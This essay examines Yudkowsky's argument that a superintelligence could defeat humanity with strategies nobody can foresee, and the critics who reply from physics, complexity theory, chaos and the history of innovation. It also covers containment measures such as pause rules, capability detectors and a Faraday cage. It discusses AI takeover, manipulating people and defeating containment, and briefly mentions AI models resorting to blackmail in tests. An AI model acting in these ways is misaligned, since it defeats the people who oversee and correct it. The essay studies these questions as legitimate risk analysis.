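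Under the rule, an AI should detect sudden gains in its own ability and pause until someone approves. Programmers who watch for these gains, ready to press a pause button, are assuming that no gain will come too fast for them to react. A list of forbidden plans is also fragile, because new options may appear that nobody thought to forbid. An AI restricted to approved kinds of plan would not use these new options.

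Designers may still estimate what the AI can do, but only for backup measures. For example, they might first design an AI that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, then put its hardware in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case the design fails.

A commenter named Paul questioned whether this standard was worth the effort. An AI may consist of many subsystems, and Paul thought it ambitious to demand safety even if one of them became omniscient while the others did not. He did not expect such large differences to arise unnoticed, and he thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a difference was safe. Someone replied that the AI should detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead, and then limit that subsystem or shut itself down.

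That reply relies heavily on the detector, which has to identify an ability as new. If the ability depends on facts that the detector lacks, it may do no better than the eleventh-century observer with the sketch. The test lets designers avoid forecasting an AI's powers only if they can get its goals and its detectors right.

### *AGI Ruin* and the 2025 book

In 2015 Yudkowsky described what it would mean for an agent to be strongly uncontainable. He made a bolder claim in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He wrote that anyone fighting a superintelligence in a poorly understood domain "should expect to be defeated by 'magic'", meaning a strategy they would not understand even if they saw it. He again uses the air conditioner as an example, this time with thirteenth-century observers, and human minds as the poorly understood domain.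 He still allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at tic-tac-toe.

Yudkowsky also applies the idea to checking an AI's plans. An AI might be used to carry out a pivotal act, a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He argues that an AI able to plan such an act must know things that humans do not, so humans could not work out all the consequences before approving it. He adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

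Yudkowsky's claim is about all the effects of an action, which makes it more plausible for large interventions in the world than for self-contained problems. Factoring looks like a counterexample, since an AI could be far better at it than humans, who could still check every answer. But they would be checking only that the factors are correct. Publishing the factors might let someone read encrypted messages, with effects that nobody could trace in advance.

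In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their "best guess" that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", which they compare to the Aztecs facing guns. Quirk quotes this guess in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review that also mentions a hypothetical ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator.

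The gun is unforeseen but quickly recognizable, because someone who has never imagined one can see that it is dangerous as soon as somebody fires it. The refrigerator is closer to strong uncontainability, because a blacksmith could follow the building instructions without knowing why the result should be cold. The source also describes technology that we did not understand was "allowed by the rules", which fits the refrigerator better than the gun.

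According to the book, it is an easy call that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and a hard call how it would do so. This is Vingean uncertainty again, but without the fixed rules and observed games that justified confidence in Deep Blue. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could win. He is less sure about a step in the book's discussion of what an AI would want, where the AI becomes smarter and invents new options for itself. He thinks the book has not proved that the AI would be creative enough. The same doubt applies to the premise that an agent can find the options its forecaster has missed.

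Yudkowsky and Soares do make one prediction about the technology itself. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, they call the particular inventions in their story speculative but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would run close to physical limits. In 2013, Yudkowsky had called any attempt to set an upper limit on a smarter agent's achievements fundamentally unreliable. On the website, he and Soares use the limits of known physics to estimate how far such an agent would get.

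## What the critics say about limits and testing

Yudkowsky accepted some limits even in section 3.11. His critics add more from mathematics, physics and the history of innovation, and some object that this kind of reasoning could never be shown to be wrong. Most are arguing against the wider belief that enough intelligence can achieve almost anything, and none of them cites section 3.11.

### The silent sky and the chemistry of lead

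Yudkowsky argues that if any means allowed travel faster than light, it would be much harder to explain why we see no sign of aliens, since civilizations from a far larger region of space could have reached us by now. He therefore doubts that anyone will ever discover a way to do it. He makes an exception for methods that need a receiver at the destination, because someone would first have to carry the receiver there slower than light. He reasons similarly that, because the present is not full of visitors from the future, even a superintelligence is unlikely to find a loophole that lets it travel back to before the time machine existed.

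Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that faster-than-light travel is possible. They think the sky has a 10 percent chance of looking empty if it is possible and a 50 percent chance if it is not. After seeing an empty sky, they should lower their estimate that such travel is possible to about 2 percent. But if they were already sure that there are no aliens, they would expect an empty sky either way and should stay at 10 percent.

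The argument also covers only feats that many civilizations would attempt and that others could notice from far away. It does not cover an AI designing a new protein or persuading a guard to open a door, because a distant astronomer could not see either one.

Yudkowsky accepts limits in well-understood fields too. Chemists have measured the rules of ordinary reactions so precisely that we can be confident no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemicals. A lead atom has 82 protons and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions don't change the nucleus. But this limit applies only to chemical methods. A particle accelerator can knock three protons out of a lead nucleus, and an agent that wants gold can also buy it. To show that an agent can't achieve a goal, a critic has to rule out every way of achieving it. Physics occasionally makes this possible. If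 current theory is right, no signal can reach the nearest star in less than four years, whatever method the sender uses.

### Problems that are too hard to compute

When Yudkowsky announced his report in 2013, a reader asked in the comments why it had so little about computational complexity, the study of how much computing different problems require. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time.

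The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is a standard example. Four cities allow three trips, but twenty allow about 60 quadrillion. If each extra city doubles the time needed, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more cities.

Yudkowsky replied, "I never thought superintelligences could solve NP-hard problems to begin with." He already assumed they were intractable and expected an intelligence explosion anyway. Evolution and human brains had managed without solving them, and he saw no reason why an AI would have to. When a reader pointed out that anyone can find the best route between four stops, he conceded that small cases are solvable. Other readers added that many useful cases are neither trivial nor impossible. In 2006, for example, a team of mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved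 it was the shortest.

Readers then discussed proteins, which are central to Yudkowsky's scenario for how an AI might gain physical power. One said that finding a protein that does a chosen job could be much harder than predicting what a given protein will do. Another described a worst case in which folding works like a secure hash, a function in which the smallest change to the input alters the whole output. In that case, an AI could design proteins only by blind trial and error.

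The reply was that evolution could not have improved proteins one small mutation at a time if folding worked like that. A stretch of DNA with 20,000 bases has only 60,000 variants that differ by a single base. If one of them is an improvement, finding it takes far less than an exhaustive search. But evolution finds only improvements close to what already exists, so its success does not show that an AI could design any protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of most catalogued proteins, many of them very accurately, without solving any NP-hard problem in general.

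Complexity theory mostly limits how reliably an agent can find the best possible solution to a large problem. The argument in Section 3.11 requires only that some hidden options be better than those on the forecaster's list, and they can be so while still being far from the best possible.

### Chaos and pinball

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so forecasts fail after a while even if the forecaster knows all the rules. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. They give the example of weather simulations, which after about ten days do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

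A companion piece from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works through a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least a distance L of 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of its expected path, by a distance e, it hits a part of the disk that faces in a slightly different direction. The angle of the surface differs by at least e/R, and the bounce doubles this difference. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error is at least:

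2L/R × e = 5e

An error the size of an atom therefore grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Knowing the ball's starting position more precisely does not help, because quantum mechanics makes its velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain.

Better instruments help little even before they reach that limit. Someone who knows the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three or four bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine more.

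Some people are nevertheless very good at pinball. AI Impacts itself explains that experts mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay made the same point about planning in general. People deal with bad weather by forecasting it and by building houses that can withstand it. An AI could likewise choose plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

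One reader argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer because a tiny push can have a large effect. Others replied that an agent steering such a system would need to know its state very precisely and keep correcting it, and would soon lose control if it lost contact. It would also struggle against other agents making their own corrections. But control does not always require detailed prediction. A double pendulum usually swings chaotically, yet rapidly vibrating its pivot can hold it upright.

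Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. This matters because Yudkowsky often uses human psychology as his example of a domain where a superintelligence would find strategies we could not recognize. Chaos would seriously hinder a plan that needs one particular person to do one particular thing three weeks from now. It would be less of a problem for a manipulator who watches how people respond and adjusts, as human con artists do, or for one who needs only one person out of many to cooperate. If each of a thousand people independently has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, at least one almost certainly will.

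Humans have invented a great deal despite living with the same chaos. Chaos could keep a superintelligence close to our level only if humans had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Heninger and Johnson do not claim this, and they accept that AI could far surpass people at many tasks. Chaos makes some hidden options worthless and adds noise to the agent's estimates of others, but an agent that can calculate how quickly the noise grows also knows which estimates to distrust.

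### Slow experiments and small innovations

The writer Kevin Kelly made a broader objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his blog The Technium. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". He argues that intelligence cannot replace experiments: "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Research on ageing must wait for cells to age, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers need real experiments to check that the omissions do not matter.

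Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science considerably, so he mainly objects to sudden leaps. That objection is weaker where the necessary data already exist, because people can badly underestimate how much can be learned from them. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who is known for working out where photographs were taken and once identified Jordan from the pavement alone. A reader objected that Rainbolt's videos show only his best guesses. But another said that AI programs trained for the same task had been much better than Rainbolt for years, so the photographs contain information that most people would miss.

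Kelly also argues that intelligence must be finite, like temperature and speed, and asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" Yudkowsky had offered some in his debate with Hanson, noting that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors. A finite limit can still be far above human ability. Kelly puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity at "greater than zero", though he considers it very unlikely.

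Robin Hanson expects machines to become better than people at nearly all mental tasks, but he does not believe a single project could get there far ahead of everyone else. In a 2011 debate (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky), he said that intelligence is "like 'betterness'", a name for a vast range of useful abilities. New York is a better city than most because of thousands of little things, and nobody could point to where its betterness is. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

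When Hanson reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in 2014, he argued that minds and software both consist of many specialized modules, so "there's no one place to improve" them. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who, on hearing that industry was coming, pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and then waving it about in the town square. In a passage from his later book *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson wrote that the idea of a local intelligence explosion "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

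In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson argues that the scenario requires three rare things at once: a very sudden advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a project that keeps it secret for a long time. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand. But a reader pointed out that the first two seem to go together, because an AI that can improve itself might advance both suddenly and broadly. If those two always occurred together, the chance of all three would be one in a hundred.

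Hanson's objection is mainly about who will find the hidden strategies. If thousands of competing AI projects each found a few, people would still be surprised by what AI could do, and estimates based on known options would still be too low. But no single project would have the whole advantage, which weakens the inference from section 3.11 that we get only one chance. Hanson's forecast of timing has held up less well. In the 2014 review, he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

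A reader of that review argued that large changes do not always require thousands of new parts. The shipping container, a valuable option that most people had overlooked, transformed world trade using ships, trucks and ports that already existed. But ports had to install new cranes and rebuild their docks, which took years. The same reader mentioned Ignaz Semmelweis, who discovered in the 1840s that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Most doctors rejected the advice for decades. An agent may find a hidden option quickly and still have to wait for other people to act on it.

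### An argument that nobody can defeat

If a critic shows that every strategy on a list would fail, a defender of section 3.11 can always reply that a superintelligence would think of something else. The defender could give this reply whether or not useful hidden strategies exist, so it is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky saw this problem and wrote that an argument that cannot be defeated is "insensitive to reality". He did not know of any procedure by which people in a world without significant unknown returns could discover that fact and plan accordingly.

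In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a similar charge against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and begin by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world. They mainly dispute the book's claim that AIs trained with current methods will have alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as AI models that resorted to blackmail in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this bad behaviour is recognizably human. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences.

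They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. This is possible, but people have many motives for sharing food, and without specific evidence the suspicion is implausible. Similarly, an AI might have a hidden way to defeat us, but that possibility alone does not make it likely. Someone defending forecasts based on historical trends made much the same complaint in a comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*: "You only appeal to uncertainty."

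Selection on variance partly answers this complaint, but it gives only the direction of the correction. It doesn't establish how likely an AI is to have a winning strategy, or how much better that strategy would be than the known ones.

Yudkowsky replies in the footnote mentioned earlier that his case does not depend on unknown unknowns. He expected critics to reason that because the argument from "magic" cannot be defeated, belief in an explosion is insensitive to reality and therefore false. The last step is a mistake, since a claim that nobody can test may still be true. His reply is a fair defence of the 2013 report, because the other ten subsections offer separate evidence. Hanson disputes much of that evidence without mentioning unknown unknowns.

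However, it does not resolve the problems with section 3.11 itself, and it is less useful for Yudkowsky's later work. In *AGI Ruin* and the 2025 book, he expects humanity to lose to strategies that nobody foresaw. Without those strategies, his forecast would depend on routes that critics can examine, such as the one through protein design, and he would have to answer their objections.

### What a test could look like

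In some narrow fields, people can find out that no useful options remain. In 2007, for example, researchers proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so even a better player cannot force a win within the rules.

The 2013 comments on protein folding suggest a weaker test for richer fields. One reader argued that if evolution stopped producing interesting new proteins, this would be evidence that the supply had run out, just as programs have stopped improving at checkers. Another objected that evolution might be stuck because it searches only near existing designs, so an engineer might still find a new way to fly after evolution had stopped finding any. A plateau is therefore stronger evidence of a real limit if several different kinds of searcher reach it and more capable ones do no better.

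Before an AI system attempts a task, forecasters could also list the strategies they expect and estimate the best result it could get. Afterwards, they would check whether the winning strategy was on the list and how far off the estimate was. If section 3.11 is right, the estimates should tend to be too low because of strategies missing from the list, and the shortfall should grow as the systems become more capable. If the estimates were right on average even for the most capable systems, the argument would be wrong for that kind of task. Such a test would meet Barnett and colleagues' demand for predictions about earlier systems, although a result for one task might not hold for a superintelligence with the whole world to act in.

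Testers should record an AI's strategies as well as its scores, because it might beat an estimate by using a familiar method faster or more patiently than people can. In that case, the forecaster would have misjudged the AI's skill rather than overlooked an option.

Examples collected after the fact are much weaker evidence. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* also describes Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, who ran a drug empire from prison, and Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender by telephone. Readers replied that Guzmán's brother was running the business, that Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribing guards, and that bank robbers surrounded by police have good reasons to give up. The essay also leaves out the prisoners who lost control of their gangs and the negotiators who failed.

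Even a surprising ability may add little to what an agent can achieve. For example, the artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot picture of New York from memory after a twenty-minute helicopter flight, with the right number of floors and windows on the buildings, but one reader remarked that a camera could have captured the same details.
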